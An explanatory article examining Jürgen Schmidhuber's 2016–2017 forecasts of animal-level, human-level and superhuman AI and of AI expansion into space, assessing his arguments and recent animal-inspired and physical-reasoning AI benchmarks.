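# Jürgen Schmidhuber's forecasts of animal-level and superhuman AI around John Markoff's 2016 profile

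## What Schmidhuber forecast in 2016 and 2017

On November 27, 2016, The New York Times published *When A.I. Matures, It May Call Jürgen Schmidhuber 'Dad'*, a profile by the technology reporter John Markoff. Schmidhuber is a German computer scientist who works on artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and consist of many simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. At the time, he was forecasting that AI would match a small animal within years and surpass people within decades, and that intelligent machines would then spread through the galaxy.

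In 2016 Schmidhuber was scientific director of IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, and a professor at the university there. He was also president of NNAISENSE, a company he had co-founded in 2014 with the stated aim of building the first practical general-purpose AI. By later accounts, Markoff's profile included a statement from Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who accused Schmidhuber of claiming credit he did not deserve. Their dispute over who invented what does not affect the forecast dates. The forecasts quoted here come from Schmidhuber's talks, essays and interviews of 2016 and 2017, not from the profile.

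### The LSTM and artificial curiosity

Schmidhuber's reputation rested mainly on the long short-term memory, or LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech and text. He developed it from the early 1990s with Sepp Hochreiter, Felix Gers, Alex Graves and other students. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which means it feeds some of its output back into itself, so its response at one moment depends on what came before. It stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections, the adjustable links between pairs of artificial neurons. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber used translation as an example. The connection strengths start out random, so the network at first outputs rubbish. The training procedure measures the difference between the output and the correct sentence, uses the difference to adjust all the connection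 strengths, and repeats this over many examples.

Earlier recurrent networks could not learn this way if the important clue lay even ten steps back, because the error signal faded or blew up as it travelled back. In a March 2016 InfoQ interview, *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, Schmidhuber said the LSTM keeps the signal stable over thousands of steps. Speech recognition has to span many steps. In a 2017 TEDxLakeComo talk, transcribed on Amara, he explained that an Android phone passes new sound data to its LSTM 100 times a second, so even a half-second word takes up fifty steps.

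But the LSTM of those years learned from a teacher's correct answers, and a crow has no such teacher. Schmidhuber conceded the point in Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), an essay under his own name, where he called the LSTM "not sufficient for a true AI". The missing part was to come from what he calls artificial curiosity, which he had worked on since 1990. It uses two networks. A controller chooses actions, and a world model tries to predict what the controller will observe next. The controller earns a reward whenever the world model gets better at its job. Schmidhuber gave an example to Carmichael, in *Artificial Intelligence Gained Consciousness in 1991*: a video of a hundred falling apples takes a lot of storage until the model notices that they all fall the same way, after which it can store the video in far fewer bits. The reward is the saving:

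reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Under this rule, the controller gets no reward for pure noise, which has no pattern to find, or for a familiar scene, whose pattern the model has already learned. It does best by looking for things the model cannot yet predict but could learn to. In effect, it devises its own experiments, as a small child does.

### The dated statements

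Three terms distinguish the levels of AI in Schmidhuber's forecasts. Animal-level AI is his own term for an AI that learns, explores and plans about as well as a crow or a small monkey. Human-level AI matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Superhuman AI is smarter than people in general, not just at one skill such as chess.

Some of these sources record Schmidhuber's words more directly than others. He wrote the Scientific American essay himself, and the TEDx talk is available as a transcript. Interviewers printed his answers at length in InfoQ, in The Hindu and in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, from April 2017. Computer Vision News printed another interview in October 2016. The source for his talk at the WIRED2016 conference is a secondhand report, Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s*,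 whose headline is wrong. In the article, Schmidhuber predicts robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050 and a colonized galaxy a few million years later.

The account here of an interview with The Guardian is also secondhand, from Axios. The Axios item is dated December 15, 2017, and refers to an interview on "Tuesday", but The Guardian ran the interview on Tuesday, April 18, 2017, so the forecast dates from April. The details in Axios also need some care. It said Schmidhuber was building an electronic brain with one billion neurons, a thousandth of the number in the human cortex. His own figures at the time were one billion *connections* in the largest LSTMs and 100,000 billion in the cortex, a ratio of one to 100,000.

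| Source | Animal-level AI | Human-level or superhuman AI | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoQ, March 2016 | "within not so many years" | Human-level "a few years or decades later" | Solar system "perhaps soon"; galaxy within a few million years |
| Computer Vision News, October 2016 | — | Machines may be better general problem solvers than people "in not so many decades" | — |
| WIRED2016 talk, via Futurism | — | — | Trillions of self-replicating factories in the asteroid belt in 2050; galaxy a few million years later |
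| Deutsche Telekom, April 2017 | "another few years", not "many decades" | AI "much cleverer than people", no date | Whole Milky Way "eventually" |
| The Guardian, April 2017, via Axios | "We aren't that many years away" | Superhuman by 2050 | Milky Way in "a couple of million years" |
| TEDxLakeComo talk, 2017, via Amara | "in not so many years" | Human-level perhaps "just a few decades" after that | Galaxy within a few hundred thousand years |
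| Scientific American, 2017 | "within not so many years" | Human-level "soon after" monkey-level | Galaxy within a few hundred thousand years |
| The Hindu, December 2017 | — | "Very surprised" if no superhuman AI "within a few decades" | AIs "will emigrate", no date |

Schmidhuber's forecasts all put animal-level AI first, then human-level AI, then expansion into space, but their timing varies. His estimate of the time needed to fill the galaxy is about ten times shorter in the Scientific American essay than in the 2016 statements. He describes the gap between animal-level and human-level AI as "a few years or decades", "just a few decades" and "soon after", the last two in the same year.

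The standard for animal-level AI also varies: sometimes it is a "little animal", sometimes a crow that can use tools, sometimes a capuchin monkey. Schmidhuber said such an AI would keep learning to plan, reason and break a wide variety of problems into subproblems it can solve quickly, but he attached no test to that description. He also had no fixed scale for the AI of the day. He told Deutsche Telekom that AI had not yet reached the level of a crow or a monkey, but according to the conference notes in Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he conceded that the best general-purpose AI was comparable to an infant animal. Both can be true, since a newborn monkey is much less capable than an adult crow, but such comparisons leave a lot of room for argument about when the goal has been reached.

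### What would count as a miss

Schmidhuber's fullest statement on animal-level AI, in the Deutsche Telekom interview, allows a wide range of dates. The interviewer asked where AI would be in five years. Schmidhuber replied that he couldn't say whether animal-level AI would take exactly five years, that it would "definitely be another couple of years", and that he didn't expect to wait "many decades".

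Counting from April 2017, a couple of years gives an earliest date of about April 2019, and the interviewer's five years would end in April 2022. The latest date depends on how many decades count as "many". Two surely do not, so on a generous reading the forecast cannot fail before April 2037. Someone who considers three decades only a few could extend the deadline to 2047. The latest date is therefore at least ten times as far from April 2017 as the earliest.

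A fairer reading is that "not so many years" means ten at most. In all five statements about animal-level AI, Schmidhuber counted in years, and he mentioned decades only once, to say that it would not take many of them. People who expect to wait longer than ten years usually say "a decade or more". On this reading, the InfoQ forecast expired in March 2026, the two from April 2017 expire in April 2027, and the Scientific American one expires in the second half of 2027. The forecast is wrong if no AI learns, explores and plans about as well as a crow by the end of 2027. Tests on actual systems are needed to determine whether one already does.

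Schmidhuber used nearly the same phrase in March 2016 and about eighteen months later, with no sign that he thought the wait had become shorter. Eighteen months is a small slip against a ten-year window, but the repetition suggests that "not so many years" expressed a general feeling of nearness rather than a date he had calculated.

Human-level AI is harder to date because Schmidhuber counted from the arrival of animal-level AI, so any delay in reaching that level pushes back the human-level date too. On the InfoQ wording, the earliest date is around 2021, if animal-level AI takes two years and human-level AI three more. The latest is around 2056, if the first step takes the full ten years and the second takes three decades. Schmidhuber also said only that human-level AI "may" follow in that time. His forecast could still be wrong about the order, even if every date held. That would happen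 if AI matched people across the full range of mental tasks while still failing at what a crow can do.

The only specific year for superhuman AI is 2050. It appears in Axios's summary of the Guardian interview, not in a direct quotation, so it is slightly less certain than a quoted date would be. It fits Schmidhuber's vaguer statements reasonably well, since "within a few decades" of late 2017 means 2047 if a few means three. The Hindu's editors changed this to "the next two decades" in the subheading, which would mean 2037, but his printed answer does not support the change. He also gave the longer timeframe to another reporter at the same Berlin conference. Science in Poland's *Scientist* reports that he would be "very surprised" if AI did not overtake people "within a few decades". Taken at face value, the 2050 forecast is wrong only if no AI is smarter than people in general by the end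 of that year.

The asteroid belt forecast is the easiest to judge because it has a place, a year and a rough number. It will be wrong if there aren't trillions of self-replicating factories in the belt by the end of 2050. Nobody alive today will live long enough to check the forecast about the galaxy.

Schmidhuber didn't give a probability for any of these forecasts. "Very surprised" implies high confidence, but it could mean 80 percent or 99 percent, and a miss would reflect much worse on him at 99. His statements about animal-level AI give even less indication of how confident he was.

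The Guardian also found a sceptic, a scientist whom Axios did not name. According to Axios, the scientist said that Schmidhuber was setting AI up to disappoint as the Segway had. Promoters of the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, ranked it with the personal computer, but it ended up as a niche product. The comparison was a weak argument about the LSTM even in 2017, when Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon were already using LSTMs in products for enormous numbers of people. It has more force against the forecast of animal-level AI. Schmidhuber told Deutsche Telekom that the LSTM was "only a small part" of what a little monkey would need, so its commercial success was little evidence of how soon the rest would arrive. But the comparison is a complaint about salesmanship. It gives no reason why the rest should fail, and it is as vague about timing as the forecasts, with no date by which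 the disappointment should have set in.

### What became of NNAISENSE

Schmidhuber hoped his own company would fulfil the forecasts, though they did not depend on any one company. He told InfoQ that he and his colleagues believed they could pull off "the big practical breakthrough that will change everything". The company's daily business was more modest. Its entry on the Swiss start-up directory startup.ch gives its founding purpose as neural networks for inspecting, modelling and controlling industrial processes, and lists work in steel and glass production, a parking project with Audi and a robotic hand with the automation firm Festo. It had 25 employees in 2018, according to BloombergQuint's *This Man Is the Godfather the AI Community Wants to Forget*.

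The Frankfurt asset manager ACATIS (2025) announced on October 2 that it had bought all of NNAISENSE, after a partnership of more than ten years. It wanted the company's "Large Investing Model", which generates coherent scenarios for financial markets. NNAISENSE had developed the model with Alex Graves, who helped develop the LSTM. The company stays in Lugano and now develops the model exclusively for ACATIS, which managed about 10 billion euros in mid-2025. In a March 2026 blog post, Schmidhuber described NNAISENSE as less focused on general AI than before and more on asset management. His biography on the 2026 website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, still gives the company's aim as building the first practical general-purpose AI.

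## The arguments behind the dates

Schmidhuber had four reasons for thinking that very capable AI was close and would then leave Earth. Computers keep getting cheaper, evolution took little time to turn monkeys into people, the gaps between major events in history seem to be shrinking, and most of the solar system's resources lie away from Earth. All four concern what comes after his nearest forecast, animal-level AI "within not so many years". In the Scientific American essay, he instead reached that forecast by extrapolating from his group's work on artificial curiosity, without any arithmetic.

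### The falling cost of computing

Schmidhuber's rule is that computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years. He starts the count in 1941, when the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished the first working program-controlled computer, which performed roughly one operation per second. Fifteen five-year periods passed between 1941 and 2016, so by 2016 the same money should have bought 10^15 (a million billion) times as much computing.

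He then applied the rule to neural networks. The largest LSTMs had 10^9 connections, and the human cortex has 10^14 (ten billion neurons with 10,000 links each, as he told Deutsche Telekom). The difference is a factor of 10^5, and five tenfold steps of five years each lead from 2017 to 2042. In an interview with the consulting firm BCG, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he said 2041. A different estimate of the brain's size has little effect on the date. If the target is the whole brain, with ten times as many connections, the date is only five years later.

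The rate matters much more, and Schmidhuber had earlier used a faster one. In *2006*, an outlook on the next 25 years of AI, Schmidhuber (2007) expected computers to become 1,000 times faster per decade for the same price, or tenfold every three years and four months. He estimated that the supercomputers of the day had about 1 percent of a brain's raw power. By 2031, he expected them to have the power of 10,000 brains, and even cheap devices to have that of several. Eleven years later, he expected cheap cortex-sized networks around 2042. The first forecast counted operations per second and the second counted connections, so they are only roughly comparable, but his date for cheap brain-scale hardware had slipped by at least eleven years.

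The slower rule fits the twentieth century well. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), Nordhaus found that computer power grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001, close to the 58 percent that Schmidhuber's rule requires. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, he later put the total gain since manual computing at a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. The rule gives a factor of ten trillion for 1941 to 2006. Nordhaus also found a sharp break around the Second World War, after a century in which efficiency had risen perhaps tenfold. That break is a good reason to start with Zuse, but it also shows that the trend has not always held and could end.

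Progress since then has mostly been slower. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Most neural networks run on graphics processors. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 470 of these chips, released between 2006 and 2021, and found that computing per dollar took 8.2 years to rise tenfold. Its successor study covers 24 AI chips and weights them by how much buyers spent on each. Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49 percent in November 2026.

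| Rate | Years for a tenfold gain | Cheap cortex-sized LSTM, counting from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold per decade (Schmidhuber, 2007) | 3.3 | about 2034 |
| Schmidhuber's 2017 rule | 5 | 2042 |
| Computers, 1940–2001 (Nordhaus) | 5.3 | about 2043 |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 5.8 | about 2046 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2021 (Epoch AI) | 8.2 | about 2058 |

Nvidia's P100 launched in 2016 and its GB300 went on sale in 2025, so comparing them covers nearly the whole period since the forecasts. Adjusted for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so Epoch AI rates it about 37 times more cost-effective. Schmidhuber's rule would have given a factor of 63 over nine years. Hardware is therefore a little over a year behind his schedule, which is a respectable result for a rule of thumb. The comparison uses purchase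 prices and the performance on the chips' specification sheets, which real programs seldom reach. Purchase prices also leave out electricity, cooling and buildings, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes for a similar series.

So the rule is roughly right about price. But it assumes a fixed budget, and AI companies have increased theirs. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. At five times a year, a factor of 10^5 takes about seven years instead of 25. Some of the extra computing goes into training on more data rather than adding connections. Still, 2042 is when cortex-sized networks should become cheap, and a rich company can buy the hardware much earlier.

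Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated a much faster rate, but for the cost of AI performance. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the same trend as a fall of 47 percent per quarter. Better chips account for only a small part of it. The 13-fold rate can't be used in Schmidhuber's calculation, because he was projecting the number of connections in a network, not the cost of a test score. Using it there would put a cortex-sized network four and a half years away, which would be meaningless. The rate also applies only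 to feats that an AI has already managed, so it can't be used to date those that no AI has managed yet.

Enough hardware does not produce intelligence by itself. An untrained LSTM with 10^14 connections would still need a training method that works at that size, a lot of experience to learn from and, without a teacher, something like artificial curiosity to set its goals. Schmidhuber's argument therefore also assumes that software will keep pace with hardware. In the 2007 outlook he asked whether it would and answered, "We are convinced they will." He based this on theoretically optimal problem solvers, which he admitted were not yet practical, and on recent progress with networks that learn sequences.

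He had better evidence that a lack of hardware holds AI back. In the same outlook, Schmidhuber recalled the failed predictions of human-level AI in the 1960s and 1970s, when computers had a tiny fraction of the brain's power. He also pointed out that the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov ran a fairly standard algorithm very fast. Both cases suggest that hardware is necessary, but not that it is sufficient. He made a weaker claim to BCG, that even without new algorithms, scaling up existing networks would bring "lots of superhuman performance results". Superhuman results on particular tasks follow fairly naturally from cheaper computing, but the forecast of an AI that is smarter than people in general also depends on the second premise.

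The rule is also hard to reconcile with the animal forecast. An animal with only a hundredth as many connections as the human cortex would have 10^12. That is three tenfold steps up from a billion connections in 2017, so a cheap network of that size would arrive in 2032, five years later than a fair reading of "not so many years" allows. Schmidhuber could answer that a good algorithm needs fewer connections than an animal does, or that someone would pay more, but either answer would mean that the date no longer follows from the computing-cost trend.

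### The comparison with evolution

For the gap between animal-level and human-level AI, Schmidhuber turned to biology. Evolution needed 3.5 billion years to produce a monkey, he argued in 2017, and then only a few tens of millions of years to produce people. Technology, he added, evolves about a million times faster. With 30 million years for the last step, the sum is:

30,000,000 years ÷ 1,000,000 = 30 years

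That agrees with his forecast of "just a few decades". But if technology is a million times faster, it should be so on the way to the monkey as well:

3,500,000,000 years ÷ 1,000,000 = 3,500 years

Counting from Zuse's computer, animal-level AI would then arrive around the year 5441.

Technology may have been faster than that. If the 75 years from 1941 to 2016 had been enough to reach animal level, technology would have run about 47 million times as fast as evolution, and at that speed the last step, from animal level to human level, would take about eight months. Schmidhuber's forecast of animal-level AI within a few years and human-level AI a few decades later would then require technology to slow down by a factor of nearly 50 after reaching animal level. He expects it to speed up, since he thinks that capable AIs will improve themselves ever faster.

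The starting point is uncertain too. At WIRED2016, according to Futurism, Schmidhuber said evolution took "just a few million years" to reach human intelligence. Dividing that by a million gives a few years instead of a few decades. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure of a million.

Another objection is that capuchin monkeys have had as much time to evolve as people since the two lineages split, but have not developed human-level intelligence. Thirty million years was enough for one lineage and not for the others, so the figure is weak evidence of how hard the step from animal-level to human-level intelligence is. Crows, his other example of an animal-level mind, are not among our ancestors.

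A looser idea remains, that seeing, moving and learning from experience took most of the work of producing human intelligence, and reasoning was a late and fairly small addition. This may well be true of evolution, since people evolved from earlier animals. But engineers can work in a different order, for example by training a network on human writing before it can handle physical objects.

### Omega and the forecast for 2015

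Schmidhuber's most specific dates came from a pattern in history. Omega, a term he took from the French thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, is the date on which the gaps between major events appear to shrink to zero. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, began with computing. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623. Charles Babbage conceived a programmable computer about two centuries later, Gödel, Turing and Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing about a century after that, and the World Wide Web followed after another half-century, in 1990. If each gap is half as long as the one before, the next upheaval is due 25 years later, in 2015. The remaining gaps add up to a finite number:

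25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years

Adding 50 years to 1990 gives Omega in 2040.

Schmidhuber called the 2015 date "a very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". He was confident, though, that the upheaval, "if any", would come from universal learning algorithms and Gödel machines. A universal learning algorithm can in principle learn any pattern that a computer could generate. A Gödel machine searches for proofs about its own code and rewrites that code once it has proved that the change will earn more reward than further searching.

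Schmidhuber's naive guess about the date did better than his confident prediction of an optimal search. Neural networks did spread through the technology industry around 2015, and Google's speech recognition switched to LSTMs that year. Anyone who considers this a radical change can count the date as correct. But the networks learned by gradient descent, the usual method of correcting errors step by step, which comes with no proof that the result is the best possible. Schmidhuber noted in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* in 2006 that nobody had yet built a practical Gödel machine. In the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2018, he acknowledged that practical successes such as machine translation came from local search by gradient descent. A defender could say that an LSTM's connection strengths amount to a program, so training one is a search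 through programs, but gradient descent is still not the *optimal* search he predicted.

The 2006 paper extended the pattern to all of human history. It measures time in lifetimes of 80 years and counts back from Omega, set at 2040, doubling the interval at every step. Modern humans start to spread from Africa 512 lifetimes, or about 41,000 years, before Omega. Agriculture comes at 128 lifetimes, writing at 64, the steam engine at four and the first commercial computers at one. The steps after that fall in 2000, 2020 and 2030. In a 2018 interview Schmidhuber used a coarser version, with events about 50,000, 13,000, 3,300, 800 and 200 years ago, each gap roughly a quarter of the one before. By then he had moved Omega from between 2030 and 2040 to about 2050.

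He allowed each date an error of "not much more than 10 percent", but some entries fall outside that range. Eight lifetimes before 2040 is the year 1400, so 10 percent allows 64 years either way. The entry for 1400 includes the Mongol Empire at its height in the late thirteenth century and the Reformation of the early sixteenth, both nearly twice that far from the date. The World Wide Web, from 1990, is listed under 2000, an error of 25 percent. With three centuries of events to choose from, almost anyone could find something important near 1400.

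Schmidhuber raised the best objection himself. He wrote that a historian in 1525 could have listed Western book printing around 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. Continuing to halve the intervals gives an Omega in about 1540. He suggested that people and their history books may give equal space to ever longer stretches of the past, so that one chapter covers the last few decades and another covers several millennia. Recent events would then seem to crowd together in any year. He also disclosed a personal motive. He was born in 1963, could not expect to live long past 2040 and was keen to see Omega.

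This objection is strong enough to defeat the argument. If the pattern comes from memory, Omega should move later each time someone recalculates it. Its shift from 2040 to 2050 in about twelve years fits this, though a single shift is weak evidence. The hardware forecast also no longer supports Omega. In the 2006 paper, Schmidhuber predicted that individual machines would approach the combined power of all human brains by 2030 to 2040. With ten billion brains and a tenfold gain every five years, a machine would reach that point 50 years after matching a single brain, or around 2092.

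### Expansion into space

Schmidhuber argues in his Scientific American essay that AIs that set their own goals would go into space because that is where the energy and materials are. He points out that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, and that space is hostile to people but suits well-designed robots. The premise about sunlight is correct, and the conclusion doesn't require every AI to want to leave. Schmidhuber expects an enormous variety of competing AIs, and even if only a few want to expand and can copy themselves, those few will fill the available space.

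The weak point in Schmidhuber's argument is its assumption that AIs will be free to choose their own goals. People build AIs for their own purposes, and an AI that pursues those purposes has no reason to emigrate unless its owners want it to. The AIs would also need to control mines, rockets and factories. The argument gives no basis for estimating when people would allow either, so it cannot support the date of 2050.

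The asteroid forecast is well within physical limits. The belt has about 3 percent of the Moon's mass, enough to give each of a trillion factories around two million tonnes of material. Self-replication makes "trillions" less absurd than it sounds, because one factory becomes a trillion after 40 doublings. If the first factory started work at the beginning of 2027, the number would have to double about every seven months to reach a trillion by the end of 2050. If the first factory requires superhuman AI, and that arrives in 2045, the number would have to double in less than two months. Schmidhuber also gave 2050 as the date for superhuman AI, which would leave almost no time to build factories that depend on it.

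As of December 2026, there are no factories in the asteroid belt, and nobody has built a factory on Earth that can copy itself from raw materials without human help. The space industry mostly launches and operates satellites around Earth. Space missions have brought back only samples of asteroid material, such as the about 120 grams that NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned from the near-Earth asteroid Bennu in 2023. The forecast still has 24 years to run, but work on the most difficult part, the first self-sufficient factory, has yet to begin.

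Both of Schmidhuber's timetables for AI to spread through the galaxy are compatible with the speed-of-light limit. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and its far edge is some 75,000 light-years from Earth, so filling it from here would take at least about 75,000 years. His 2017 figure of a "few hundred thousand years", taken as 300,000, requires an average speed of a quarter of the speed of light, counting the time spent stopping to build new factories. His 2016 figure of a "few million years", taken as three million, requires 2.5 percent. Schmidhuber would send the AIs themselves by radio, at the speed of light, but he conceded that putting the receivers in place would take considerable time. A spacecraft would have to carry the first receiver to each new star, and the Voyager 1 probe travels at less than 0.01 percent of the speed of light.

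## Tests of whether AI has reached the level of an animal

Schmidhuber's description of animal-level AI in Scientific American and the tool-using crow of his TEDx talk are detailed enough to make a checklist of five abilities:

1. It keeps learning and builds new skills on old ones.
2. It explores out of curiosity, without a teacher.
3. It plans, and reasons about what will happen.
4. It splits many kinds of problems into parts it can solve.
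5. It learns to use tools.

### What a crow can do

New Caledonian crows make tools from sticks, stems and leaves in the wild. For *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, researchers placed food out of reach of eight crows and gave them pieces that fitted together, each too short to reach the food. None of the crows had met the task before. Four joined pieces into a tool that worked, and whether they did so depended on where the food was. One crow also built tools from three and four pieces when it needed them. Apart from a few captive great apes, the researchers knew of no other animals that had joined pieces into tools.

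Trial and error is a poor explanation for how the crows make these tools, because a crow gets nothing for joining two pieces until the finished tool reaches the food. To match the crows, a machine would have to judge that each piece is too short, work out that two joined would be long enough, fit them together with a gripper and use the result, without having practiced on such tools. That takes planning, breaking the problem into parts and using tools.

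*New Caledonian crows infer the weight of objects from observing their movements* describes an earlier experiment in which crows handled objects of their own accord and learned which were heavy. They seemed to remember this later, when they encountered a device that opened only if they dropped something heavy into it. This is close to what Schmidhuber means by artificial curiosity, since the crows learned about weight before they had any use for it.

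But crows also make surprising mistakes. In *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, crows first learned to push down a platform with their beaks. When they began dropping stones on it, they ignored the stones' weight, although only heavy ones would work. Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues (2011), in *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types*, gave crows a tube of water with food floating out of reach. The birds did not think of dropping stones in to raise the water, but they learned to do it quickly, and some threw away useless objects before seeing their effect on the water. A machine at the level of a crow can therefore fail some of these tests, as the crows did.

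### AI in tests designed for animals

The Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, tested AIs on tasks adapted from animal research. Each AI steered a ball around a simulated arena to find food, which might be at the end of a maze, roll behind a wall or be reachable only by pushing a block. Developers knew which objects could appear, but the organisers kept the 300 tasks secret, so nobody could train an AI on them.

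In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the AIs on 40 of the tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.61 and the AIs 0.34. The AIs did about as well as the children when they only had to reach food in the open or choose between rewards in plain view, but much worse when food was behind an obstacle or rolled out of sight. The AIs' scores also changed when the walls, floor and ceiling had unusual colours, which suggests that some had learned shortcuts. Both groups did poorly with tools, though at least six children solved each task.

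The children had twice as long per task to allow for their slower reactions, but the researchers had already excluded the AIs that could not manage basic navigation. A bigger problem for judging Schmidhuber's forecast is that the study compared the AIs with children and did not include crows. An AI that does worse than an eight-year-old may still be as intelligent as a crow.

In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) later tested Dreamer-v3, an AI closer to Schmidhuber's own design. Dreamer-v3 learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to work out how to act, much as his controller uses a world model. They trained it on one version of each of the 300 tasks and tested it on all 900 versions. Despite this advantage over the original entrants, who had never seen the tasks, it would have come 25th of 64 in the competition. A simple program with hand-written rules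 for steering towards food would have come 27th. PPO, a widely used learning method, would have finished one place below a program that moved at random.

The same researchers also built a virtual version of the box in which psychologists teach animals to press a lever for food. Dreamer-v3 learned to press the button, and it did better when it began training right in front of the button and then started from farther back in stages. Building new skills on old ones in this way is the first ability on the checklist. But people designed the stages, whereas Schmidhuber's animal-level AI would set its own.

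Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the same 40 tasks as the children. Each model received a picture of the arena, wrote commands such as "turn 90 degrees", then received another picture. The models passed some tasks in the two easiest levels but few harder ones. They never beat the ten best competition entrants, and the children did better than the models throughout. Giving the models a worked example made little difference.

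Some of these failures came from poor steering. The models often lined up with the food and just missed it, and because they received no pictures while moving, they could turn past it without detecting it. The researchers also started every task from scratch to save money, so the models, unlike the children, could not carry what they learned from one task to the next. All three models date from 2024 and are well behind those of December 2026, so the result is mainly useful as a baseline.

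### Tests of physical understanding

Babies a few months old look longer at a box that should fall and doesn't. Researchers now test AI similarly, with pairs of videos that match except that one shows something impossible, such as a ball rolling through a brick. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) found in *IntPhys 2* that people judged 96.4 percent of such videos correctly. The best of eight AI models, Meta's V-JEPA 2, judged 57.5 percent correctly, where guessing would give 50. V-JEPA 2 predicts how a video will continue, and the researchers treated a large prediction error as a sign of surprise.

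A year later, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, reached 93.3 percent on the same benchmark using image-recognition networks trained only on still pictures. These networks turn each video frame into a list of numbers. The method compares two videos and picks the one whose numbers change less smoothly as the impossible one. This is easier than the task people had, because they judged each video by itself. Internò and colleagues do not claim that the networks reason about physics. A nearly human score on this test is therefore weak evidence of the third ability, reasoning about what will happen.

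Examining the models' internal signals has not settled the question either. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) describes an attempt to tell from V-JEPA 2's internal signals whether an event was possible, which worked only about 58 percent of the time. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether a model's surprise occurs at the place and time of the impossible event. They used a small model that was early in its training on video from cameras worn by young children. They tested it on 150 pairs of videos, each with one normal video and one showing an impossible event. Averaged over the whole picture, the model's surprise correctly identified the impossible video in 66 pairs. In 19 of those, however, its surprise was lower at the impossible event itself than at the same spot in the normal video, so it had identified the right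 video for the wrong reason.

Asking for a prediction is a more direct test. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, for example, the first picture shows a box resting just inside the edge of a table, and the second shows it a few millimetres too far out, so it will fall. An AI has to get both pictures right, so guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. The best of 11 video models averaged 18.3 percent across real and simulated scenes. The models did worse than guessing because they usually produced the same outcome for both pictures, which guarantees one mistake.

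The information needed was in the pictures, however. Gemini 4 Argon, a language model that also accepts images, did far better when it answered in words:

| Method | Real-world pairs with both outcomes right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best video model | 31.3% |
| Best video model, told the outcome in advance | 86.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, from the picture alone | 87.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, writing code to measure the picture | 93.3% |

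The measuring code helped most near the tipping point. With the code, Gemini's accuracy rose from 74.2 percent to over 99 percent on simulated scenes that moved an object past its tipping point in small steps. Gemini measured the scene before working out what would happen, a good example of the fourth ability, splitting a problem into parts. It was still at a disadvantage to a crow, which could push the box.

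Keeping track of hidden objects is also hard for video models. Researchers have tested infants, several primate species and four species of parrot by hiding a reward in a cup. Zhang, Yu and colleagues gave 14 video models similar puzzles in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026). In one, a ball is under one of three cups on a turntable, which makes a half-turn. Seedance 2.5 animated the turn correctly but then showed the wrong cup being lifted. In another, three balls roll into a tunnel, but four came out in Gemini Omni Flash 1.1's video.

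Zhang and colleagues also trained their own model on 1.5 million clips of such puzzles. It lifted the right cup, and human raters placed it third of the 14, though it was only eighth on collisions. The test used the same 150 types of scene as the training clips, so the result shows that training on a type of puzzle helps with puzzles of that type. The raters chose which of two videos they preferred, so the ranking does not measure how often any model was right.

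### Robots and Schmidhuber's move to Sakana AI

None of these tests requires an AI to pick anything up, which a crow must do to build a tool. Practice in the real world is slow and breaks things, so developers would like robots to practise first in a world simulated by a video model. That works only if the simulation gets the consequences right. A robot cannot learn where to put down a cup from a model that predicts the cup will stay put even past the table's edge. Two of the models Luo and colleagues tested were made for robots, and they scored only 8.0 and 6.3 percent.

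These scores do not measure how often robots succeed, because a robot can watch what it is doing and correct itself. It may handle a cup well even if its software predicts the next few seconds badly. A language model's skill at judging pictures also does not necessarily carry over to moving objects. *ME-Brain-1.0* (2026), which describes an AI for robots, points out that developers train general-purpose agents mainly for text, code and web pages, not for the layout of physical spaces or the movements of a robot.

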